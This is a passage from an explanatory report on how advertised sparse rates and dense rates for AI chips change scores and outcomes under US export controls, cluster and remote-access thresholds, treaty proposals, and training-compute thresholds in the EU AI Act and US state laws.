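The uncertainty does not affect the whole wafer's classification, because even the lowest dense score is more than 40 times the limit of 4,800. But it could affect the classification of a smaller chip with the same circuits. The wafer consists of 84 identical dies of about 550 square millimetres each. If Cerebras sold one die separately for data centres, the three dense estimates would give TPPs of about 2,380, 2,980 and 3,840. The lower two would put the die in 3A090.b. The highest would put it in 3A090.a, because its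 performance density would be 7.0, above the limit of 5.92. The advertised sparse rate would give a TPP of 23,800, above the 21,000 ceiling for case-by-case review.

### Moffett's 32-fold claim

Moffett AI, a start-up based in Shenzhen, sells cards for running trained models. *Moffett Antoum* (Xiao, 2023) describes the chip on these cards, which uses a pattern similar to 2:4 but more flexible. Software divides the weights into banks of 16, 32 or 64 and keeps the same number of non-zero weights in every bank. At the highest sparsity setting, it keeps one weight in 32. A bank of 64 then takes up 28 bits instead of 512, because it stores only two 8-bit weights, each with a 6-bit position label.

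The chip's dense rate can be calculated from its circuits. It has four processor groups, each with eight clusters of 72 processing elements, and each element performs eight multiply-accumulates per cycle, for a total of 18,432. At 800 million cycles per second and two operations per multiply-accumulate, the chip performs 29.5 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is the dense rate Moffett publishes. With sparsity, the circuits run at the same speed, but the advertised rate is up to 32 times as high, at 944 trillion, because it also counts the multiplications they skip.

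Moffett's largest card from that time, the S30, carries three of these chips. Joshi's *Moffett Chip Targets AI Sparsity* reports that Moffett rates the card at 2.8 quadrillion operations per second, although its actual performance is 88.5 trillion. Joshi calls this rating method a "common marketing trick". EE Times China's *Moffett S40 Computing Card* (2024) describes a later card with the same architecture and the same 32-fold claim.

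Entry 3A090 rates each chip, not the whole card. The Antoum's TPP is 29.5 × 8 = 236 at the dense rate and 7,552 at the sparse rate, so whether the entry covers the chip depends on which rate is used. Xiao points out that the chip can process dense matrices without using extra memory, so under the dense-matrix note the dense rate clearly applies and 3A090 does not cover the chip. Adding the chip's separate 16-bit vector unit would raise its TPP by only 59.

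### Loihi 2 and synaptic operations

Neuromorphic chips are modeled on how nerve cells communicate. On Intel's Loihi 2, an artificial neuron sends a signal, called a spike, through its connections, called synapses, only when it has output to send. For each synapse the spike reaches, the chip performs a synaptic operation, which uses the connection's weight to update the receiving neuron. Neurons that send no spikes cause no synaptic operations, so the number of operations depends on the data as well as the network.

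Intel (2024) announced Hala Point, a system of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, and gave two very different rates for it. Hala Point performs up to 20 quadrillion operations per second when running conventional neural networks, and its capacity is over 380 trillion 8-bit synapses per second. If each synapse takes one multiply-accumulate, counted as two operations, the second rate is over 760 trillion operations per second, about one twenty-sixth of the first.

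Skipped work would explain the difference. In the test behind Intel's efficiency figure, pruning left only one connection in ten, and only one neuron in ten was active, so the chips had to perform about one multiplication in a hundred. If Intel counted the 20 quadrillion the same way, the system actually performed about 200 trillion operations per second, well within its capacity of 760 trillion.

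The larger figure, divided among 1,152 chips, gives 17.4 trillion operations per second per chip and a TPP of 139. The synaptic rate gives 0.66 trillion and a TPP of about 5. If the spikes carried 32-bit numbers, the longer bit length would raise that TPP to only 21. The simplest kind of spike carries no number, so the chip only adds the weight, and there is no multiply-accumulate for the TPP formula to count.

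Loihi 2 is far outside 3A090 whichever operation rate is used. The choice of rate matters for 3A991, which is more lightly restricted and whose 2023 text has no dense-matrix note. Intel's larger figure puts each chip above that entry's threshold of 8 trillion operations per second, while the synaptic rate puts it well below.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's notes to 3A090, the advanced-computing entries for complete computers depend on whether a computer contains a chip that meets the 3A090 limits. The number of chips in Hala Point therefore does not bring the system under those entries. Adding up TPP for a licence application is a separate step.

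In this table, rates are in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Advertised rate | Dense or performed rate | TPP from advertised rate | TPP from dense or performed rate | Does the choice affect 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, 4-bit | 50,000 | 35,000 | 200,000 | 140,000 | No |
| WSE-3 Turbo, 16-bit | 250,000 | 25,000 | 4,000,000 | 400,000 | No |
| Antoum, 8-bit | 944 | 29.5 | 7,552 | 236 | Yes |
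| Loihi 2, 8-bit | 17.4 | 0.66 | 139 | 5 | No |

### A chip without a dense mode

Suppose a chip performs 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second and its manufacturer advertises a 32-fold gain from sparsity. The dense rate gives a TPP of 800, and the advertised rate of 3,200 trillion gives 25,600. If the chip has a dense mode, the note applies and its TPP is 800. If the manufacturer removes that mode, so that the chip accepts only weights with one non-zero value in every 32, the chip no longer seems to process "both sparse and dense matrices", and the note may not apply.

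On a literal reading, the dense-matrix note then does not apply. The general instruction to use the highest rate the manufacturer claims applies instead, which gives a TPP of 25,600. That puts the chip under 3A090.a and above the ceiling for case-by-case review of exports to China.

The alternative is to count only the operations the chip performs. The TPP formula uses the peak rate of "multiply-accumulate computation", and a chip that skips a multiplication has not computed it. On this reading, the TPP is 800 and the entry does not cover the chip.

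A respectable legal argument supports the literal reading. If skipped operations never counted, the dense-matrix note would be unnecessary, and lawyers usually avoid interpretations that leave a provision without effect. But some notes to 3A090 are only explanations, such as the one saying that a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations on data sheets. The dense-matrix note could likewise be a warning about data sheets. The literal reading also produces a perverse result, since removing a useful feature would multiply a chip's score by 32, and adding even a slow dense mode would bring it back down.

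Another reason to doubt that a sparse-only matrix chip exists is that any dense matrix is a sum of sparse ones. For example, the row (3, 5) is (3, 0) plus (0, 5). Software could split a dense matrix into 32 matrices that each fit the chip's pattern, multiply by them in turn and add the results. The chip would then perform every multiplication the dense matrix requires, at a rate of at most 100 trillion operations per second. If "provide processing" includes this method, the note applies after all and the TPP is at most 800.

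A TPP of 800 is the better answer, but the text does not guarantee it. A manufacturer with such a chip should ask the Bureau for a formal classification before exporting it.

### How much of a 32-fold gain a model could use

The low score understates what the chip can do if real models benefit enough from skipping zeros. With a TPP of 800, the chip would match a dense chip at the 4,800 limit if skipping zeros made a whole model run six times as fast. Even if multiplications by pruned weights ran a full 32 times as fast, they would have to take up about 86% of the model's dense running time to produce that speedup. If they took up 60%, the model would run only about 2.4 times as fast.

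The model would also have to work with 97% of those weights set to zero. The heavily pruned network that Mishra and colleagues cite lost only about 92% of its weights, which would allow a gain of at most about 13 times. For Cerebras' chips, The Next Platform puts the gain from sparsity at two to ten times, depending on the data.

Moffett's demonstrations also fall short of the maximum. In Xiao's presentation, an image-sharpening model processed 9 frames per second in its original form and 59 on Moffett's smallest card after eightfold compression, about 6.6 times as many. Moffett's results in MLPerf, an industry benchmark, are from the open division, which allows entrants to alter the model. They do not show how fast the cards would run an unpruned model.

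Xiao also gives response times for BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on eight S30 cards with 32-fold weight sparsity. For a batch of eight requests, the time rose from 22.6 milliseconds with a context of 256 tokens to 205.5 milliseconds with 8,192 tokens. The increase was almost exactly linear, on top of a fixed time of about 17 milliseconds. It comes mainly from attention to earlier tokens, which pruning weights does not reduce.

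These times give a generous estimate of the whole model's speedup if we assume that the entire fixed part would take 32 times as long with dense weights, or about 534 milliseconds. Sparsity would then make BLOOM about 24 times as fast with the short context but only 3.5 times as fast with the long one. A chip with a dense TPP of 800 would perform like a dense chip rated at about 19,000 in the first case and 2,800 in the second. The rule could therefore badly underrate a sparse chip for short contexts, provided the pruned model is still good enough to use.

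Vendors could claim even larger gains by counting the operations skipped by idle experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Xiao lists such models among the types of sparsity in AI. But any chip can leave an expert idle, so the saving comes from the model and should not raise a chip's score.

### The density limit and the list of chip types

The performance density test does not bring in chips with a low dense TPP, because density is calculated from that same TPP and the test applies only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. If the 800-point chip had a die of 100 square millimetres, its density would be 8, above the 5.92 limit, but the entry still would not cover it.

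A designer could go further and hold the dense 8-bit rate just below 200 trillion operations per second. The TPP would then be below 1,600, and the chip would fall outside the entry whatever its die size. With a 32-fold gain, the designer could still advertise almost 6,400 trillion operations per second, more than three times the H100's dense 8-bit rate.

The entry's list of chip types doesn't help either. It includes every design discussed here, since it names neural processors, in-memory processors, accelerators and application-specific chips, among others. But a listed chip must still reach the TPP and density limits to be covered.

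The presumption for chip factories can cover some sparse chips because it initially applies regardless of TPP. A large sparse chip from a designer who is neither approved nor authorised could need a licence to leave the factory despite a TPP of 800. The presumption binds only the companies that make and package the chip, so anyone else who exports it still relies on the dense score.

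## Adding up the chips in a cluster

Some rules set thresholds for a cluster, a group of chips with network links fast enough for them to work on one task. A cluster's peak rate is the number of chips multiplied by the peak rate of each. Counting skipped operations doubles each chip's rate, so it also doubles the cluster's rate and halves the number of chips needed to reach a threshold. For a large data centre, the difference can be tens of thousands of chips.

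### The 10^20 threshold

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to report large computing clusters to the government, and had a separate threshold for training totals. A cluster qualified if its machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. The order did not name a number format or mention sparsity, so the number of H100s needed to reach the threshold depends on which speed from the chip's data sheet is used.

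| Rate used | Trillions of operations per second per chip | H100s needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit | 989.5 | About 101,000 |
| Sparse 16-bit or dense 8-bit | 1,979 | About 50,500 |
| Sparse 8-bit | 3,958 | About 25,300 |

The words "for training AI" support using a dense rate, because 2:4 circuits do not speed up an ordinary training run. "Theoretical maximum" supports using the fastest format the chip can train in, and an H100 can train with 8-bit numbers. The best reading is therefore the dense 8-bit rate, which gives about 50,500 chips, but a company that trained in 16 bits could reasonably have argued for 101,000.

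At least one cluster fell between those two numbers. In September 2024, while the order was in force, Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus was running with 100,000 H100s. At the dense 16-bit rate, those chips add up to 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second, about 1% below the threshold. At the dense 8-bit rate, they reach almost twice the threshold.

That same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule to carry out the order. The proposed rule kept the 10^20 threshold but added "without sparsity", which would have ruled out the lowest chip count. It still did not specify a number format, so counts of 101,000 and 50,500 chips both remained possible. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Bureau had finalised the rule.

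Leaving out the format matters more with newer chips, which gain much of their speed from using shorter numbers. Reaching 10^20 would take 25,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips at the dense 16-bit rate, about 5,700 at the dense 8-bit rate and 2,900 at the dense 4-bit rate. At the sparse 4-bit rate, it would take 2,000. The choice of format therefore changes the result by a factor of almost nine, while the choice between dense and sparse changes it by a factor of about 1.4.

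### Aggregate TPP

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP scores of all the chips. It avoids most of this ambiguity because each score already adjusts for bit length and uses the dense rate. In the notes to 3A090, reprinted by the customs and logistics company Gomsa (2026), a TPP of 4,800 corresponds to 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, relied heavily on this measure. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for smaller quantities and trusted buyers. An unofficial copy of the text, AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), includes an exception for up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer in a calendar year. That is equivalent to 1,699 H100 chips at 15,832 TPP each.

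The rule used larger totals elsewhere. Trusted buyers in allied countries had to sign a certificate, but exporters had to send it to the Bureau of Industry and Security only if the buyer was receiving a cumulative 253 million TPP. Most other countries had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. The Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* gave no allocations for later years, citing changes in the AI industry and in national security needs.

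| Limit in the diffusion rule | TPP | H100s at the dense rate | H100s if the sparse rate counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly exports to one buyer without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,699 | 849 |
| Purchases for which the Bureau wanted the certificate | 253 million | 15,980 | 7,990 |
| Allocation for one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,898 | 24,949 |

The effect of smaller uncertainties about a chip's score also grows with the number of chips. Including the H100's ordinary arithmetic circuits in its score would cut the yearly exception by about 200 chips, to 1,496.

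The rule also used aggregate TPP to calculate a percentage. Certain trusted data-centre companies could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside a list of approved countries, according to CustomsMobile. Choosing dense or sparse rates changes this percentage unless sparsity speeds up every chip by the same factor. Suppose a company has 24 million TPP of H100s abroad and 76 million TPP of chips without a sparse mode at home, both counted at dense rates. Its share abroad is 24% at dense rates but about 39% (48 ÷ 124) at sparse rates, because only the H100s' TPP doubles.

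### What became of the diffusion rule

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The rule's text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US regulations, although many accounts treated the announcement as the end of the rule.

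A year later, Congress's audit agency, the GAO, examined the announcement and found that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect until the department formally removed it (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The department had also been working on a new rule for AI chip exports, but it withdrew the draft in March 2026 without giving a reason (Freifeld, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, 2026). Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) still described the diffusion rule as awaiting formal rescission.

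The Bureau of Industry and Security finally rescinded it on 19 November 2026, with immediate effect, so most of its text is no longer part of the Code. Morrison Foerster identifies two parts that remain: a licence exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips, and the worldwide reach of a rule on foreign chips made with US technology. Neither preserves the allowance of 26.9 million TPP, which existed only as an exception to the worldwide licence requirement that the Bureau has removed.

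Older copies can be misleading on this point. The August 2026 version at CustomsMobile still includes instructions for licence applicants on calculating TPP for countries with an allocation. An exporter who finds those instructions should check the copy's date.

### The 12 million threshold for remote access

The November rule that ended the diffusion rule also introduced an aggregate limit. Before then, US export controls had not stopped a foreign data centre from renting remote access to its chips to a Chinese company. The law firm Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces that position to an opinion the Bureau gave in 2009.

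Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. At the dense rate, the 758th H100 would exceed the limit, compared with the 379th if sparse rates counted.

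According to Morrison Foerster, the total covers linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several buildings. The Bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

The limit is low enough that the choice of rate can matter for a single rack of the newest hardware. A rack of 72 Rubins is below the limit at its dense total of 10.08 million TPP but above it at its sparse total of 14.4 million. Exceeding the limit would take 31 of Cerebras' WSE-3 Turbo wafers at the dense rate but only four at the advertised rate. 3A090 defines TPP, so the dense rate should apply here too. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule and could ask the Bureau to state this explicitly.

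TPP also does not measure how long a customer uses the chips. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 758 H100s would take a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A developer that rented them for a week would have the same aggregate TPP but would perform about 2% as many operations.

### Supercomputers and "AI exaflops"

Supercomputer announcements often give speeds in "AI exaflops". An exaflop here is 10^18 operations per second, so the old cluster threshold was 100 exaflops. "AI" means that the figure is for the short number formats common in AI, not the 64-bit numbers that scientific simulations usually need. Readers cannot tell from the term which short format the figure assumes or whether it includes sparsity.

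Dividing a cluster's announced speed by its number of chips usually shows which operation rate was used. The UK's Isambard-AI has 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 units and an advertised speed of 21 exaflops, or about 3,850 trillion operations per second per unit. Each GH200 contains one processor with the same matrix rates as the H100, so the advertised speed must be based on the sparse 8-bit rate of 3,958 trillion, with the total rounded down. At the dense 16-bit rate, the machine's peak is 5.4 exaflops.

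Switzerland's Alps has about twice the peak performance of Isambard-AI on any consistent measure, but its announced figure is slightly lower. Its backers announced 20 exaflops of AI performance in 2021, and the finished machine has 10,752 GH200s, almost twice as many as Isambard-AI. The announced figure works out at about 1,860 trillion operations per second per chip, close to the dense 8-bit rate.

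NVIDIA announced that JUPITER, in Germany, would deliver more than 90 exaflops "for AI training" from close to 24,000 GH200s. This is again the sparse 8-bit rate, despite the mention of training. Taken at face value, the figure would put JUPITER just below the old threshold of 100 exaflops, but its dense 16-bit peak is less than a quarter of that threshold.

In October 2025, Oracle announced a cluster of up to 800,000 NVIDIA chips with a peak of 16 zettaflops (16,000 exaflops), the largest figure of this kind. That is 20,000 trillion operations per second per chip, the sparse 4-bit rate of both the GB200 and GB300. The cluster's dense 4-bit peak would be 8,000 exaflops with GB200 chips and 12,000 with GB300 chips.

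| System | Chips | Announced exaflops | Dense 8-bit exaflops | Dense 16-bit exaflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 21 | 10.8 | 5.4 |
| Alps | 10,752 | 20 | 21.3 | 10.6 |
| JUPITER | About 24,000 | Over 90 | 47.5 | 23.7 |
| Oracle's cluster | Up to 800,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |

The speed Oracle announced is eight times the cluster's dense 16-bit peak. Sparsity accounts for at most a factor of two, and the rest comes from using 4-bit numbers.

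### H100-equivalents in bills and treaty proposals

Legislators have mostly taken their approach to dense and sparse operations from existing rules. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined a computing cluster with the same 10^20 figure as the executive order and likewise had no sparsity rule. Neither the state's 2025 law nor the Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, sets a cluster threshold. The Chip Security Act identifies the chips it covers through export-control entries such as 3A090, so the dense-matrix note applies even though the bill doesn't repeat it.

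Treaty proposals tend to measure a cluster's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it. If a chip and the H100 gain equally from sparsity, dividing their dense rates gives the same result as dividing their sparse rates. Mixing the two causes errors. Google's Ironwood, which has no 2:4 sparsity mode, equals 2.3 H100s when its dense 8-bit rate is divided by the H100's dense rate, but only 1.2 when it is divided by the H100's sparse rate.

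A count in H100-equivalents also needs to specify a number format, because the ratio between chips depends on it. One Rubin equals 4 H100s at the dense 16-bit rate and 8.8 at the dense 8-bit rate or by TPP. Dividing Rubin's sparse 4-bit rate by the H100's dense 8-bit rate would give 25.

A draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 would place clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents under international monitoring. It defines the unit as 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which can only be the H100's dense rate, and also gives a TPP of 15,840. The two definitions agree for an H100 but give different counts for newer chips. An owner could have three Rubins without monitoring under the 16-bit rate, but only one under TPP. A treaty with a limit this low should say which definition takes priority.

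In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest an even lower limit, equal to eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. This limit is easy to apply to chips from that year, but a regulator would still have to choose which rate to use when comparing later chips with them.

### Checking a cluster figure

Before comparing a cluster's speed with a threshold or with another cluster:

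1. Find the number format. If the announcement does not give it, divide the total by the number of chips and look for the result on the chip's data sheet.
2. Check whether the matching rate is dense or sparse. One number can be both, as 1,979 trillion is for the H100, so the format has to come from somewhere else in that case. Take the dense rate from the data sheet instead of halving the sparse one.
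3. Ask whether the speed is a peak or a measured result. Isambard-AI achieved about 0.22 exaflops in the 64-bit test used to rank supercomputers, roughly a hundredth of its advertised AI speed. Most of that gap comes from the longer numbers and the absence of sparsity, but the machine also ran at only about 60% of its 64-bit matrix peak.

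## What the training-compute laws say about skipped operations

The US chip rule requires exporters to rate a chip on dense matrices. No law that sets a threshold in training operations contains a similar instruction, so developers must infer from more general wording whether skipped operations count. The EU provides the most guidance, because the European Commission has published detailed advice on estimating training compute. The US and South Korean laws provide little beyond the threshold itself.

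### What the EU includes in the total

Whether skipped operations count toward training compute depends on the threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act sets the threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 floating-point operations, and the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains which operations to count.

For the 10^23 threshold, which indicates a general-purpose model, developers count only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For the 10^25 threshold, they count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the forward passes used to generate synthetic training data, unless that data is publicly accessible.

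Suppose a developer performs 8 × 10^24 operations in training. Beforehand, it had a model with 100 billion active parameters write 15 trillion tokens of private training text. Writing takes only forward passes, at about two operations per active parameter per token:

2 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24

The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. If the developer kept only a tenth of the text, the total would not change, because the Commission also counts discarded samples. The developer could have generated the text on a chip such as NVIDIA's Rubin, which can skip operations when it runs a finished model, so skipped operations can matter even when the training run itself is dense.

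The Commission lets developers leave out several other kinds of compute:

- Tests of the finished model, and research that helps only through the lessons staff learn from it.
- Training for auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score another model's answers.
- Training for the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs. If the parent writes private training data, those forward passes still count.
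- Recomputed activations, which are intermediate results that a chip discards to save memory and later calculates again.

A developer who starts from existing weights, or merges the weights of several models, has to add the compute that went into those weights.

Training compute also determines when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. The European Commission sets the threshold at one-third of the original model's training compute, so both numbers have to use the same kind of count. If the original run performed 3 × 10^24 operations and the modification 1.2 × 10^24, the share is 40%, which is above the threshold. If the original developer had published an all-parameter count of 1.2 × 10^25, using that number would give only 10%, which is below it.

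### The error margin, the two methods and precision

Developers may use any method if they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The true total behind a reported 8 × 10^24 could therefore be between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25. If the reported figure is above about 7.7 × 10^24, the true total could exceed the threshold.

Even with the Commission's margin, it matters whether skipped operations are counted. If a developer reports 6 × 10^24 performed operations and the correct measure is a dense-equivalent count of 1.2 × 10^25, the error is 100% of the reported figure. The difference between the two counts stays within the margin only if skipping removes less than about 23% of the operations. The Commission allows the margin because precise estimates are hard to obtain, and that difficulty does not justify letting developers choose what to count.

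Developers can estimate total compute from the time their chips spent on the work or from the model's architecture. For a dense run, the two methods should roughly agree. When hardware skips zeros, they agree only if the developer counts the same kind of operation in both. The Commission expects developers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, and a note on skipped operations belongs in that record.

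In the EU total, all operations count equally, whatever their floating-point precision. TPP instead gives a 16-bit operation four times the weight of a 4-bit one. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 4-bit training may finish sooner, but the EU total doesn't change if the number of operations stays the same.

The treatment of integer arithmetic is less clear. The AI Act defines a floating-point operation as a mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. Under a literal reading, a model trained entirely with integers would have a count of zero. But the Commission's instruction to count "all operations" equally suggests that integer operations count too, so a developer would be unwise to rely on the literal definition.

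### The case for counting performed operations

The wording of both the annex and the Act favours counting only the operations performed, although the annex does not mention mixture-of-experts models, structured sparsity or zero skipping.

Article 51 refers to computation "used" for training, and a chip that skips a multiplication uses no computation on it. The phrase "directly contributing to parameter updates" also excludes the skipped operations of idle experts, because when a token does not pass through an expert, the backward pass produces no correction for that expert's weights. The European Commission also describes the architecture-based method as an estimate of "the number of operations performed".

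The Act's structure supports this reading more strongly than any single phrase does. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with technical progress, and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples. Zero skipping is such an improvement. Under the Act, the Commission accounts for greater efficiency by moving the threshold, which would be unnecessary if developers had to add back the operations they had saved.

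Annex XIII of the Act lists the number of parameters and the amount of training compute as separate criteria the Commission can use to designate models below the threshold. An all-parameter count would mix the two by raising a model's compute figure for weights that the model stores but does not use on a given token.

### The best contrary reading

The strongest evidence against counting the operations a chip actually performs is that developers may leave out recomputed activations, which the chip does perform. This could mean that the Commission wants a standard measure of the mathematics in a training run, unaffected by engineering techniques. On that reading, skipping operations should not lower the total, just as recomputing them does not raise it, so developers would report dense-equivalent operations.

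Counting only the operations performed can also put identical models on different sides of the threshold. Suppose two developers train the same model on the same data, with many weights fixed at zero. One uses chips that multiply by the zeros and performs 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The other uses chips that skip a quarter of these operations and performs 9 × 10^24. Only the first developer's model is above the threshold.

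However, the exclusion for recomputation gives no reason to add operations that never took place. It prevents double counting, because recomputing an activation repeats a step that the developer has already counted. Treating identical models differently is a drawback, but it comes with any threshold based on compute. A better training algorithm can also produce an equally capable model with fewer operations, and nobody suggests adding the saved operations back.

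A different argument favours counting all parameters. The Commission says it chose training compute partly because it combines the number of parameters and training examples in one figure, which is "typically proportional" to their product. The six-operations formula also uses the total number of parameters. But the Commission limits that formula to "some dense" language models, in which every parameter is active, so it doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models.

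The case for leaving out idle experts is therefore strong, and the case for leaving out skipped zeros is good but less certain. The Commission excludes recomputation, so its count does not always match the operations the hardware performed. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### What changed after the April 2025 draft

The Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, published an earlier, clearer draft in April 2025 as *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. Several changes in the final version affect how developers count operations.

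| Subject | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold indicating a general-purpose model | 10^22 | 10^23 |
| Parameters in the six-operations formula | Those "active per forward pass" | All parameters, for "some dense" language models |
| Mixture-of-experts models | Mentioned as a way of combining smaller models | Not mentioned in the annex |
| Peak rate in the A100 example | 300 trillion per second, with "no sparsity" | 300 trillion per second, with no comment on sparsity |
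| Tolerance | Approximations that change the result by less than 5% | Overall error of up to 30% |
| When a modifier becomes a provider | Above one-third of the relevant threshold, in most cases | Above one-third of the original model's compute |

The Commission deleted the word "active" and added the word "dense" to the same passage. The draft formula covered large transformers in general, the design behind most language models, so it had to exclude idle parameters. The final formula doesn't need that exclusion because it covers only dense models, which have no idle parameters. Although the deletion could be cited to support an all-parameter count, the two edits together look like a decision to leave mixture-of-experts models out of the formula without changing what counts as an operation.

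The draft's one direct mention of mixture-of-experts models was also misleading. Under the draft, developers who combined smaller models into one were to include the compute used to train each. That suits a model assembled from models that were already trained, but developers usually train all the experts together from the start. The final version instead uses merging and averaging weights as its examples.

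Removing "no sparsity" did not change the Commission's figure for the A100, which is still 300 trillion operations per second, the chip's dense 16-bit rate rounded down. The Commission's H100 example uses 989 trillion, which is also a dense rate. These examples are good evidence that the Commission expects developers to take the dense rate from a data sheet, although it no longer says so.

The draft deserves limited weight because the AI Office said the draft did not prejudge the final decision. Orrick, which compares the two versions in *EU Commission* (2025), expects the guidelines to change further as technology does.

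### The EU rules in late 2026

The European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. European Parliament Research gives 29 May as the date of adoption, but the regulation is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. Its title does not suggest a new way to count operations. Developers can check the current wording of Article 51 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the amendments marked.

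Pressure to change the threshold itself has grown. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the European Commission had not committed to one. As of May 2026, the web page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the July 2025 version.

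The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can now fine a provider for mistakes, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models placed on the market before 2 August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 threshold or learning that a model will reach it. In the notification, the provider can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies so far and plans to use its formal powers when those discussions fail. A developer whose performed count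 is below 10^25 but whose dense-equivalent count is above it should therefore give the AI Office both figures and ask which one applies.

### US federal thresholds

The now-revoked Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order covered integer operations, which the EU definition may not, but it had no rule on bit length or skipped operations.

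The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed reporting rule added "without sparsity" to the threshold for a cluster's speed but not to the one for a training run. This may be because a cluster's theoretical peak comes from data sheets, where vendors often quote sparse rates, while a training total starts from the operations actually performed. One could also argue that the Bureau meant to include skipped operations in training totals, but the first explanation is simpler.

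The January 2025 diffusion rule created another training threshold in ECCN 4E091, a new entry on the export-control list that covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Exporters would have had to count operations to know whether they needed a licence to send a file of weights abroad. The Bureau removed the entry when it rescinded the diffusion rule in November 2026, so the entry's technical notes no longer have legal force.

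The Treasury's rules on US investment in Chinese technology companies, which took effect on 2 January 2025, also set compute thresholds. Investors must notify the Treasury about certain investments in companies developing AI systems trained with more than 10^23 operations. The rules prohibit such investments if the system is trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if it is trained mainly on biological sequence data. The rules refer to "computational operations" and give integer and floating-point operations as examples, again without mentioning sparsity. Congress ordered new regulations in December 2025, so a later version may apply.

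These thresholds are low enough that the counting method could decide a case. If training a Chinese company's model took 4 × 10^24 operations counting only those performed, but 1.6 × 10^25 counting every parameter as active, the investment would require a notification under the first method and be prohibited under the second.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations of computing power. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Many of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

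The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 referred to "computational operations", with integer and floating-point operations as examples, and also required a compute cost above $100 million. A cost test would have avoided some of the trouble with skipped operations, since a developer pays for chip time however the operations are counted. Amendments in 2026 replaced that definition with one modelled on California's.

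The phrase "trained using" supports a performed count for the same reason as "used" in the EU Act. The main contrary argument is also weaker in these states, because neither law excludes recomputed activations. But without that exclusion, a strict performed count can be higher than the EU total. Recomputing every activation repeats the forward pass, which raises the usual six operations per parameter per token to eight. A run with an EU total of 8 × 10^25 would then perform about 1.07 × 10^26 operations, above both states' thresholds.

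Synthetic data can make a developer's EU total higher than its California total. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for training and 2 × 10^25 to generate synthetic training text that it keeps private. The EU total is 1.1 × 10^26. California's list of what to include does not mention synthetic data, so the developer could argue for a total of 9 × 10^25. That argument is uncertain because the law does not present its list as complete.

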